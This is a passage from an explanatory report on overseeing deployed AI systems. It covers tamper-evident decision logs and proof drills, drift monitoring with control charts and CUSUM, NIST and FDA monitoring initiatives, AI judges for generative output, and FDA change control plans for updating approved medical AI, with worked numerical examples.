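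Neither standard was final in autumn 2026. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia (2026) lists a 12-week enquiry on the European draft, a round of national comments and votes, so it ended around 20 August. Under an exceptional procedure in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that passes the enquiry can skip the formal vote. The standards bodies would then deal with the comments in the next version, so the first edition could contain faults that reviewers had already reported. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), from the European Parliament's research service, says that only the standard on quality management had been published by October. The catalogue entry for prEN 18229-1 gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties apply.

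ISO/IEC 24970 is further along. Smith reported in June that it had reached the final draft stage, and DIN's project page *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still listed it as a final draft in November.

### The proof drill

A deployer can test its records before anyone complains. In March 2026 Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on the governance of large software systems, proposed a "proof drill" in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*. It borrows from cybersecurity, where organisations rehearse incidents because written plans can hide weaknesses. The drill has four steps:

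1. Pick one recent case in which the AI output changed a decision, a priority or another step with consequences.
2. Give a team from several departments a time limit to assemble the evidence. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work, and a limit that varies with the risk.
3. Have an independent reviewer follow the case from beginning to end using only that evidence.
4. Treat each gap as a weakness in the organisation's controls, name someone to fix it, and repeat the test.

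The file must contain a timestamped account of the input, output, action and any human edits. It must identify the model, instructions and settings in use, and show where the key inputs came from. It must also name the person responsible for review and explain any important changes made afterwards. The loan record also includes the reviewer's screen and the time spent on the case, which Bouzoukas does not expressly require.

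According to Bouzoukas, a failed drill does not prove wrongdoing, but it gives a supervisor a reason to demand repairs. A single successful drill is weak evidence that a bank can reconstruct its decisions. If the bank can't reconstruct 10% of them, one randomly chosen case has a 10% chance of revealing the problem. The bank would have to test 29 cases for a 95% chance, by the same calculation as for rare errors in validation.

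At one drill a month, this would take almost two and a half years, so a bank with many decisions should reconstruct several in each drill. Someone outside the lending department should choose them at random, because staff may otherwise pick well-kept files. Staff may also be tempted to add a missing reason to the file during the 72 hours allowed, so the inspector needs a way to tell whether each entry existed before the request.

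### Protection against alteration

An append-only log lets users add entries but not change or delete them. When the bank discovers the error in June, it adds an entry linked to the one from March.

A hash chain makes later changes visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from data. Even a small change to the data produces a different fingerprint. Each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

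hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

Suppose the refusal is entry 500 in a log of 2,000. If someone changes the recorded time from 41 seconds to four minutes, the hash of entry 500 no longer matches the one used to calculate entry 501's hash. An inspector can detect the mismatch by recalculating the chain.

A person who controls the whole log could change the entry and recalculate the hashes that follow. To prevent this, the bank can send the latest hash to an outside organisation every day. A forger would then have to change the outside copy too, although entries added since the last hash was sent remain exposed. *Decision Trace Schema* cites work by Schneier and Kelsey on a related limit: a secure log can reveal changes to entries written before a break-in, but it can't stop the intruder from deleting entries or adding false ones afterwards.

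A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites research on how record-keeping for accountability changes organisations. Most respondents who reported a change considered it positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, chose favourable categories or falsified entries. Software should therefore record times and screen contents automatically. The officer still has to give the reason for the decision, and the bank can compare it with the recorded screen contents.

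### Retention, privacy and trade secrets

The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, which can be too short. Interval cancers like those in the MASAI trial may appear up to two years after screening, so a clinic that deletes its logs after six months could not investigate many of them. The European draft's rule on irreversible harm would require a longer period.

Data protection law limits how long organisations may keep personal data, and a full loan record contains a lot of it. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970, as summarised in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), reserves long-term storage for logs needed for regulatory or legal purposes. One question in the compliance checklist of *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) is whether to log the full content or only metadata, such as the time and the component that ran. Metadata would show that model 4.2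 scored the applicant at 10:14, but not that it used the wrong debts.

Deletion can also conflict with a hash chain, since removing an entry breaks the chain. The bank can avoid this by storing personal data separately and putting only a hash of it in the chain. It should add a long random value to the data before calculating the hash, because otherwise an outsider could guess likely incomes or birth dates and test each guess. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes the data and the random value, and the chain remains intact. The bank can then no longer reconstruct the decision, so it must choose a deletion date that allows for complaints and for harms that take time to appear.

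Trade secrets are a different problem because the provider may not want a customer or competitor to see the model or its instructions. Bouzoukas would allow redaction, structured summaries and controlled access, provided that a reviewer can still verify the evidence, which for a summary means checking it against the original. For example, the bank could store a hash of the model file, and an inspector could check it against the file on the provider's premises.

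### Agents and records spread over several firms

An agent may take dozens of steps to refuse a loan, such as fetching a credit report, asking another company's agent to confirm the applicant's job, and sending the refusal letter. The bank needs to know which tool the agent called at each step, with what parameters, what the tool returned, and whose permission the agent was using. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record all of this except permissions, along with the agent's rejected plans and how retrieved information affected its decisions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* adds the authority under which the system acted.

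Permissions and settings change, so the record should include their history too. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the need to reconstruct who changed which configuration, on which model version, with which approvals and for which client. If the agent could send refusals without an officer's approval, the bank should be able to find out who gave it that permission.

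The Singapore document makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping records coherent across firms. That operator can pass a common case number to every firm, but can't recover a log that the credit bureau has already deleted. The bank's contracts should therefore set retention periods and deadlines for producing evidence. The firms also need accurate clocks. If two clocks differ by three seconds, the bank may not be able to tell whether the agent received the job confirmation before or after it refused the loan.

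When the agent uses another company's model, the bank should log the request, the answer and the model's version, as the recruitment checklist suggests. Health care has some experience with keeping records across organisations. CEN's *Health informatics* (2026), a draft revision of ISO 27789, covers audit trails for electronic health records across systems and organisations. These trails record what people and systems do with health information, so a hospital would still need to record an AI tool's settings and output.

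### What a complete record leaves open

A decision can be wrong even if its log is complete. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that many logs hold enough data to replay a decision but not enough to judge whether the process was appropriate. If the bank reruns model 4.2 with debts of €900, it gets 11% every time, and only evidence from outside the log shows that the debts belonged to someone else. A single record also cannot show whether the model overestimates risk for a whole group of applicants. That requires validation on many cases.

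Written reasoning needs similar caution. A generative model's explanation for refusing a loan, such as high debts, is itself an output and may leave out what actually influenced the answer. To test it, the bank can lower the debts in the application and run the case many times. If the refusal rate stays the same, the debts were probably not the deciding factor.

### Grade

Reconstructing individual decisions from complete records is unproven in every field, and so is the proof drill. An inspector can repeat a drill, but there is no agreed pass mark. The two logging standards are still drafts, and Bouzoukas reports no results from organisations that have tried the drill.

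Hash chains are partly established as a way to detect altered records. An inspector with the log and an outside copy of the latest hash can repeat the calculation, and the log passes only if every hash matches. Measurements from working AI deployments are missing.

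## Monitoring performance after deployment

Comparing many of the records that explain individual decisions can also show whether a system still performs as well as it did at validation. Monitoring means comparing recent results with a baseline and alerting a named person when the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

### Three kinds of drift

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing. Separating three kinds of change is more useful for monitoring, because they appear in different data and need different fixes.

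The inputs can change while their relation to outcomes stays the same. If a hospital opens a ward for elderly patients, the haemorrhage tool receives many more scans of older brains. If it was always less sensitive on those scans, its average sensitivity falls, even though it reads each kind of scan as well as before.

The outcome can also become more or less common. When a wave of COVID-19 ends, a tool that detects the disease on chest X-rays is right about a smaller share of the patients it flags, as is the haemorrhage tool in a clinic where bleeds are rare. The hospital may then need a different threshold, even though the tool has not become worse.

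Finally, the relation between inputs and outcomes can change. For example, surgeons at a hospital may begin to give antibiotics before more operations to prevent infection. A prescription then no longer indicates the same risk of sepsis, and a model that uses antibiotics as an input, as the first Epic sepsis model did, will raise more false alarms. Changing the alert threshold would help only partly, and the provider may have to retrain the model.

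### What to monitor

Before launch, the deployer should take an expected value for each measurement from the validation results, set an alarm limit, decide how often to check, and name the person who must investigate an alarm. The examples below use an invented hospital that scans the heads of 500 patients a month, 50 of whom have a bleed. Its haemorrhage tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, so it raises about 90 flags a month.

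Inputs are the easiest to monitor because the data are available the same day and need no ground truth. The hospital can count missing values and unreadable images, and track patients' ages and the scanners in use. Credit-risk teams often summarise such changes with the population stability index, which compares the share of cases in each group at baseline with the share now:

index = sum over groups of (share now − share at baseline) × ln(share now ÷ share at baseline)

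If applicants under 30 rise from 20% to 35% of the total, the index is about 0.11. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.1 are worth investigating and values above 0.25 indicate a major shift. The index does not show whether the model has become less accurate, since the model may score young applicants just as well as older ones.

Outputs are also available immediately. If the tool's flags suddenly fall from 90 a month to 20, something has probably broken. A slower loss of performance is much harder to detect from outputs. If sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%, monthly flags fall only from 90 to 85, while chance alone typically moves the count by about nine in either direction.

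Comparing the tool's results with ground truth is the most informative way to measure its performance, and the most expensive. As in validation, the hospital must include scans that the tool did not flag, because those contain the bleeds it missed. Radiologists read every head scan anyway, so they find most of these bleeds, although they are not fully independent judges if they have seen the tool's result. Where nobody routinely checks unflagged cases, the deployer needs to check a random sample. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 patients with a bleed, or 1,400 randomly chosen scans at this hospital.

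The deployer should then repeat the comparison for a few subgroups chosen in advance, such as older patients or those scanned on a particular machine, because the average can stay steady while the tool gets better for one group and worse for another.

A change in how often reviewers override the tool can reflect a change in the tool or in the reviewers. More overrides may mean that the tool is making more errors or that a new radiologist is stricter. Fewer may mean that the tool has improved or that radiologists have stopped checking its output. Seeded errors can help to tell whether radiologists have stopped checking, because they would then catch fewer of these errors, whereas an improvement in the tool would not lower the number they catch.

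After an alarm, the investigator should check the data feed first, because a renamed laboratory test or an empty field is quick to find and fix. They should then check the mix of patients, the software version and staff behaviour.

### Control charts and CUSUM

A control chart plots a measurement over time with a limit that it should rarely cross by chance. For missed bleeds, let *n* be the number of confirmed bleeds in a month and p₀ the expected miss rate, here 50 and 10%. The usual limit lies three standard deviations above the expected number of misses:

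limit = n × p₀ + 3 × √[n × p₀ × (1 − p₀)] = 5 + 3 × 2.12 ≈ 11.4

The chart therefore raises an alarm at 12 misses in a month. If the tool's sensitivity remains at 90%, a false alarm occurs about once in 26 years. If sensitivity falls to 80%, the tool misses 10 bleeds in an average month, and the chance of 12 or more is about 29%. Detection then takes about three and a half months on average (1 ÷ 0.29). If final diagnoses reach the database two months late, the average rises to five and a half months, during which the tool misses about 27 more bleeds than it would have at 90%.

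The control chart wastes information because it judges each month alone. Three months with 8, 11 and 9 misses would not set it off, although all three are well above the expected 5. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + misses in month t − k)

The sum S starts at zero, and the chart signals an alarm when it reaches a limit *h*. The allowance *k* lies between the misses expected from a sound system and those expected after the fall that the hospital wants to detect. With p₁ as the miss rate after the fall, here 20%, the standard formula is:

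k = n × ln[(1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ ln[p₁ × (1 − p₀) ÷ (p₀ × (1 − p₁))] ≈ 7.3

For simplicity, the hospital could use k = 7 and h = 6. The three months in the example bring the sum to 1, 5 and 7, so the CUSUM signals in the third month. With these settings it raises false alarms about as rarely as the control chart, which makes a fair comparison possible:

| Sensitivity | Average time to an alarm, control chart | Average time to an alarm, CUSUM |
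|---|---|---|
| 90% (no fall) | 26 years | 25 years |
| 85% | 16 months | 8 months |
| 80% | 3.5 months | 2.6 months |
| 70% | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |

The CUSUM's advantage is greatest for small, lasting falls in performance. The two methods detect a sudden collapse equally fast, so a hospital can reasonably run both. These figures assume 50 bleeds every month, but in practice the number varies, so the hospital has to recalculate the limit and the allowance each month. It may also receive harder cases in some months. A risk-adjusted CUSUM accounts for this by calculating the expected misses from that month's patients instead of using a fixed 10%.

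Splitting the data by subgroup slows detection. Suppose there are five age groups with 10 bleeds a month each, and each group's control chart signals when the tool misses four or more in a month. One group's chart would then take about eight months on average to detect the fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Together, the five charts would raise a false alarm about every 16 months. Each extra subgroup adds false alarms, which take staff time to investigate.

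Medicine used these methods long before it used AI. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites work that retrospectively applied a related test to deaths in the Bristol heart surgery scandal and among the patients of Harold Shipman, a British family doctor and serial killer. There is less evidence for AI systems. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used CUSUM to track the sensitivity of software that reads mammograms. It found few false alarms and short delays in detecting changes, but the changes were simulated.

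### When outcomes arrive late or never

Sepsis usually becomes clear within days, but an interval cancer may take two years to appear. A bank may wait a year or more to see whether a borrower defaults. Recent cases look better than they are because some bad outcomes have not happened yet. The bank should therefore compare loans of the same age, for example by counting how many of each month's new loans default within 12 months.

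Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan or whether a blocked payment was really fraudulent. A bank can learn more by letting through a small random share of low-value cases, though it will lose money on some of them. A benefits authority can have a second official decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's output. A clinic that can't wait two years to count interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) can ask extra radiologists to read a sample of mammograms now. This is quicker but will miss cancers that aren't yet visible.

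Without ground truth, a deployer can still estimate performance from the system's own probabilities. If these are accurate, adding them up gives the expected number of patients with a bleed:

estimated sensitivity = sum of probabilities for flagged patients ÷ sum of probabilities for all patients

In the invented hospital, the 90 flagged patients have an average probability of 50%, which gives 45 expected bleeds. The 410 others average about 1.2%, which gives another 5. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 45 ÷ 50, or 90%. This estimate will track changes in the mix of patients as long as the probabilities remain accurate. But if a new scanner made some bleeds so faint that the tool gave them a probability of 1%, true sensitivity could fall to 80% while the estimate stayed at about 89%, because those bleeds would add almost nothing to the expected total.

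Software can also compare new inputs with old ones directly. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of detection methods, describes a study that applied CUSUM to a measure of distance between earlier and later audio recordings used to detect COVID-19. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes statistical tests for such comparisons, with separate tests for changes in patients' characteristics and for changes in how these relate to outcomes. It notes that measuring a loss of performance requires ground truth, which is often late, costly or unavailable. Tests on inputs are therefore best used as an early warning, to help the hospital decide when to pay for a sample of confirmed diagnoses.

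### When the system changes the outcome it predicts

A system can look less accurate when its warnings lead to treatment that prevents the predicted illness. In a hypothetical hospital, 100 patients would develop septic shock without early treatment. A model flags 300 patients, including 60 of those 100, and early antibiotics prevent shock in half of the 60. The hospital's records then show 70 patients with shock, of whom the model flagged 30, so it appears to have identified 43% of cases rather than 60%.

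| | True performance | Performance in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 20% | 10% |

If a provider retrained the model on these records, the model would learn that the patients it had helped to save were at low risk. The opposite bias can also occur. If alerts lead staff to record more mild sepsis, as may have happened in the before-and-after study by Cull and others, the model appears more accurate than it is.

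The cleanest remedy is to withhold alerts from a random sample of patients and compare the outcomes. An ethics committee might accept this for a reminder about a follow-up appointment but is unlikely to accept it for a trusted sepsis alarm. Hospitals that introduce a tool ward by ward can compare the wards that have the alerts with those still waiting, and the comparison is more reliable if they choose the order at random. Hospitals can also use the results of the silent test before launch as a baseline, though it becomes less relevant as patients and treatment change. A hospital that can do none of this should at least record when each alert arrived and when treatment began, so that an analyst can identify cases in which the alert may have changed the outcome.

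### Small sites

A rural hospital with five confirmed bleeds a month would set its control limit at three misses a month and take an average of 17 months to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Many small hospitals use predictive models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found them in the record systems of 65% of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, compared with 94% of those with 400 or more.

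Ten similar hospitals that pool their data have 50 bleeds a month and can detect a fault in the shared software as fast as a large hospital. A fault at only one of them is hard to detect, because a fall in its detection rate from 90% to 80% adds half a miss a month to the pool's expected total of five. A small hospital should therefore join a pooled scheme to monitor performance and watch its own inputs for local problems such as a new scanner. The members must first agree on ground truth, since one definition of sepsis gave more than twice as many cases as another in the test by Dutta and colleagues.

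### How many hospitals monitor and what they find

Huang and colleagues used a national survey that covers 2,562 US hospitals. About three-quarters had predictive models in their record systems. The survey lets hospitals say whether they had evaluated all or most of their models:

| Reported evaluation | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Bias | 45.0% | 56.9% |
| Monitoring after launch | – | 58.1% |

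The trend is encouraging, but the figures are weak evidence of good monitoring. Chief information officers usually completed the survey, which was voluntary, although Huang and colleagues weighted the answers to allow for the smaller and more rural hospitals that did not respond. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes a similar question about what proportion of its predictive AI a hospital had evaluated with local data. A hospital that looks at one chart a year could give the same answer as one that runs a monthly CUSUM.

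Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. A hospital that does not know the developer is unlikely to learn about a new version or a known fault.

Published reports of what routine monitoring caught are much rarer. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 diagnostic system whose AUROC averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use and ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 between periods. That range alone does not show drift, because AUROC also varies by chance when each period contains few patients. The periodic review at the drug company with the packaging site found a real fault, but only after months of use. SR 26-2 recommends ongoing monitoring for banks but does not report how many already do it or what they have found.

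### NIST AI 800-4

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. It sorts this material into six categories. The examples in the table apply these categories to the haemorrhage tool.

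| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Has the tool's sensitivity fallen? |
| Operational | Does its result arrive before the radiologist opens the scan? |
| Human factors | Do radiologists still correct its errors? |
| Security | Could an intruder alter the scans or the results? |
| Compliance | Does the hospital keep the logs for as long as the law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Do some groups of patients get worse care because of it? |

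Their main conclusion is that best practices, validated methods and even common terms for monitoring are "nascent". Practitioners complained that they had no trusted standards and often did not know what to measure. One asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Rao and colleagues also list drift detection among the barriers and leave open how often to monitor. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which they think may mean researchers have neglected the subject.

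The report focuses on generative AI and collects opinions and published claims. It did not test any monitoring method, so "nascent" does not mean that control charts fail. Their statistical properties are well understood, as the worked example shows, but evidence is missing on how they perform on AI systems in use, where diagnoses arrive late and staff are busy.

### The FDA's request for comment and what followed

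The FDA asked the medical industry a similar question on 30 September 2025 (Newberger, *Request for Comments*, 2025). It wanted to know how manufacturers and hospitals measure the performance of AI devices in use, which data they rely on, what prompts further investigation and how they respond when performance declines. It was particularly interested in methods that clinics already use at scale and that real-world evidence supports. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The request stated that it was not guidance and did not set out the agency's expectations.

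In an earlier draft of guidance, from early 2025, the FDA proposed that manufacturers plan how they will collect data after launch, find the causes of any decline in performance and correct it (Yoo and Bailey, 2025, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*). The draft was still not final in October 2026, when MedTech Dive's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reported that the FDA hoped to finish it within 12 months. Such a plan also leaves a practical problem, because the manufacturer knows the software but needs diagnoses that the hospital holds.

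The agency has begun to pay for work on that gap. *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports that ECRI, a US nonprofit that studies the safety of medical technology, has a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use and is looking for hospitals to take part. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the project will analyse 12 months of data and publish dashboards, and that recruitment runs until March 2027. If the 12 months begin after recruitment ends, the first results are unlikely before 2028. Such pooled data could help small hospitals most, provided that participants report diagnoses as well as alerts.

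### Monitoring generative systems

A note written by a generative model rarely has a single correct answer, so a hospital has to define which errors matter, such as a missing follow-up instruction or an invented allergy, before it can find and count them in free text. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative medical devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three methods discussed in the FDA paper: repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples, and monitoring for drift.

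Repeating a benchmark means giving the system the same test cases every month. Since the cases do not change, a lower score points to a change in the system, such as an update by the company that supplies the underlying model. Each case needs several runs because the system's answers vary. The benchmark will not detect a change in the patients, so the hospital also has to sample real notes.

At three minutes each, a clinician needs ten hours a month to check 200 consultation notes written by software. Hospitals may therefore want an AI "judge", a model that scores the output of another. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* gives an example in which clinicians auditing such notes might find that more and more lack follow-up instructions, while the judge's scores hold steady. The article proposes using a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to track how often clinicians disagree with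 the judge in random audits. If they normally disagree on 10 of the 200 notes, a rise to an average of 20 would have about a 50% chance of crossing a three-standard-deviation limit in any one month. An alarm could mean that the judge, the software or the mix of patients has changed, so staff would have to investigate all three.

The FDA is also funding the development and testing of a "jury" of several language models that evaluates AI-written radiology reports across a million examinations (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). Using several models can average out their random mistakes but not a mistake they all share, so the jury's evaluations still need to be compared with those of radiologists.

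A more controversial question in the discussion paper is whether the FDA could accept greater uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. The argument in favour is that no test before launch can cover every question that patients will put to an open-ended system. But monitoring detects harm only after some patients have suffered it, and nobody has yet shown that the available methods detect it quickly. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed a similar trade-off for other devices, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it. The discussion paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

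### Grade

Using control charts or CUSUM to monitor a predictive system's performance against ground truth is partly established in hospitals and banking. The deployer can set a numerical limit in writing, and an inspector with the same records can recalculate every alarm. Evidence is lacking that these charts detect real faults in working AI deployments early enough to prevent harm. The practice is unproven where ground truth never becomes available, as with many decisions in public administration.

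Monitoring only inputs, outputs or overrides is an unproven way to detect a loss of performance in every field, because there is no agreed limit for telling harmless changes from harmful ones. It is still worth doing because it costs little and finds broken data feeds quickly.

Monitoring of generative systems is unproven in every field. Repeated benchmarks, sampled review and AI judges have no agreed pass marks, and no published results from deployments show that they reduce harm. An inspector could rerun a benchmark, but sampled review is harder to check because two clinicians reading the same notes may disagree about which ones contain an error.

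## Controlling changes to an approved system

When monitoring reveals a fault, the usual remedy is to change the software, but the changed version is not the one that passed validation. In the US, the FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, so many later changes need a new application (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found a median wait of 162 days for AI devices authorised in 2024. If the haemorrhage tool began to miss bleeds on a new scanner, hospitals might keep using the faulty version for five months after its maker had a corrected one ready.

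### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A predetermined change control plan lets the maker carry out listed changes without a new application. Congress gave the FDA the power to authorise such plans in 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a new edition of the FDA's 2024 guidance of the same title. It is not binding, but once the FDA has authorised a plan with a device, the maker must follow it. A plan has three parts:

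- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the performance the maker expects from it and how often updates may occur. It also states whether people or software will make the change, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, and release it.
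- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including bias, and then the combined effect of all of them.

The FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Change a plan could cover | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | A claim to predict that a patient will become unstable |
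| Skin lesion software for doctors | Smartphones whose cameras meet a stated minimum | Heat-sensing cameras, or a version for patients |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, or more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |

A listed change also normally needs a new application if the maker departs from the protocol, for example by establishing ground truth differently. Most changes to the plan itself normally need one too. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan gives no general permission to replace the model.

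Users should learn from the labelling that the device has a change control plan and that updates may change how it performs. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data behind it and the current performance. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined how makers intend to tell users about updates. Of the plans that covered notification, 70% used labelling or instructions, 33% a notice in the software and 30% direct correspondence, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Radiologists seldom reread instructions, so a notice beside the tool's result is more likely to reach them.

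The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that the provider defined when the system was first assessed for conformity with the Act. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs (2026)*, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A hospital that deploys the haemorrhage tool and retrains it on its own scans, in a way the maker had not planned, could therefore take on the maker's duties.

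### A worked plan for the haemorrhage tool

The FDA leaves the numbers to the maker. A plan for retraining the haemorrhage tool might contain these steps, with invented figures:

1. The maker retrains the model when a hospital's chart of missed bleeds raises an alarm that investigators trace to the model, or when it has 5,000 new scans with confirmed diagnoses.
2. It keeps a locked test set of 2,000 scans with a bleed and 2,000 without, from hospitals that supplied no training data. The developers cannot open it.
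3. The new version may not lose 2 percentage points or more of sensitivity or specificity. In each of three subgroups (patients over 75, patients with earlier brain surgery and scans from the newest scanner), it may not lose 5 points or more of sensitivity. The 95% confidence interval for each difference must exclude a loss of that size.
4. The new version then runs silently for a month beside the old one at five hospitals. Radiologists see only the old version's results, and a separate team examines every scan on which the two disagree.
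5. The maker releases the new version to a tenth of its customers, waits a month and then releases it to the rest. The version number appears beside each result.
6. The old version stays installed. The hospital returns to it if missed bleeds cross the alarm limit or if results stop arriving on time.

The size of the test set depends on how often the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 6% of bleeds and are equally good, the number of bleeds that gives the new version a 95% chance of passing the sensitivity limit is:

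n = 0.06 × [(1.96 + 1.645) ÷ 0.02]² ≈ 1,950

The same formula gives about 310 bleeds for each subgroup, because the permitted loss is larger for subgroups. An equally good version with a 95% chance of passing each of five limits would pass all five about 77% of the time (0.95⁵) if the results were independent. Adding subgroups therefore protects more patients but blocks more sound updates, unless the maker collects more scans.

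A month of silent running at five hospitals covers about 2,500 scans but only 250 bleeds, too few to confirm sensitivity to within 2 percentage points. It is better at exposing practical faults, such as the new version misreading files from one scanner. Rollback doesn't help patients whose scans the faulty version has already read, so the hospital should rerun those scans on the old version and have a radiologist check any whose results change.

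### Reusing a test set

Suppose the developers train 20 new versions, all with a true sensitivity of 90%, and test each on the same 200 bleeds. Some will score above 90% by luck. If each pair of versions disagrees on 6% of bleeds, the best of the 20 will score about 92.3% on average, 2.3 points above its true sensitivity. With 2,000 bleeds, the overstatement shrinks to about 0.7 points.

Repeated testing also weakens the limits. A version that is truly 2 points worse than the old one has a 2.5% chance of passing the sensitivity limit. If the developers test 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes rises to as much as 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰), or about 20% if the versions share errors to the extent assumed above.

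To prevent this, developers can compare the candidates on separate data and submit only the best one to the locked test set. Someone outside the team should hold the test set and tell the developers only whether the candidate passed or failed. The plan should also limit the number of attempts. If it allows five, reducing the chance of a wrong pass on each attempt from 2.5% to 0.5% keeps the overall chance at no more than 2.5%. After the fifth attempt, the developers need new test scans.

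In its 2024 edition, the FDA asks makers who reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it, but does not set a maximum number of uses. It also allows a maker to repeat a failed test if the cause of the failure is unrelated to the plan. Those repeats should count towards the limit, or a maker could keep finding reasons to repeat the test. *BRIDGE (2026)* proposes an acceptance gate to block false improvements in updates, and cites a method by Dwork and others that keeps a test set usable for longer by giving developers only limited, slightly randomised feedback.

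Developers who use an AI judge to help select an update may end up fitting the model to the judge's preferences. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update selected this way.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose the maker compares each new version only with the one before it. Five updates that each lose almost 2 points would take sensitivity from 90% to just above 80%, and the invented hospital's tool would miss about 10 of its 50 monthly bleeds instead of 5. The test in the worked plan would stop most losses of that size. But a version that is 1 point worse has about a 44% chance of passing the sensitivity limit, so in about 11 attempts the maker would release five such versions, bringing sensitivity down to 85%.

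The remedy is to compare every new version with the original as well, so that the 2-point limit applies to the total loss. The FDA's 2024 edition recommends testing against both the original and the latest version. Testing against the latest version matters because an update can undo earlier gains. If the third version reached 95%, a fourth at 90% would match the original but lose all of the third's gains. The maker must keep the original in working order and run it on the new test scans, since its old score came from different patients.

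US law applies the same idea when one company's device is compared with another's. Most AI devices reach the market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that if the existing device has a plan for later changes, the new device must be compared with the version that preceded any changes made under that plan. A later version can be used only if the FDA has cleared it separately.

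China's medical device regulator also measures change from a fixed point. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, retraining on new data counts as a minor change and needs no new submission unless performance differs from the last registration by a statistically significant amount. This rule can favour makers with small test sets. If two versions disagree on 6 of 100 bleeds and the new version misses 5 of those 6, its sensitivity is 4 percentage points lower, but the difference is not statistically significant. The worked plan avoids this by requiring the maker to rule out a loss, which is harder with a small test set.

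### How many devices have plans and how updates have performed

The Congressional Research Service counts about 1,450 AI devices authorised by the FDA. Only a minority of recent ones have change control plans. The consultancy Innolitics publishes its own counts, most recently in *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

| Count | Devices authorised | Devices with plans |
|---|---|---|
| Dabek and colleagues, 2023–2025 | 794 | 43 (5.4%) |
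| Almarie and colleagues, 2024 | 168 | 28 (16.7%) |
| Innolitics, 2025 | 295 | 30 (10%) |
| Innolitics, second quarter of 2026 | 86 | 12 (14%) |

These counts conflict, probably because the researchers used different definitions or sources. The second and third rows add up to 58 plans in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. Public information on the plans is also incomplete. Dabek and colleagues found that 72% reported all four elements they looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the notification plan and the impact assessment.

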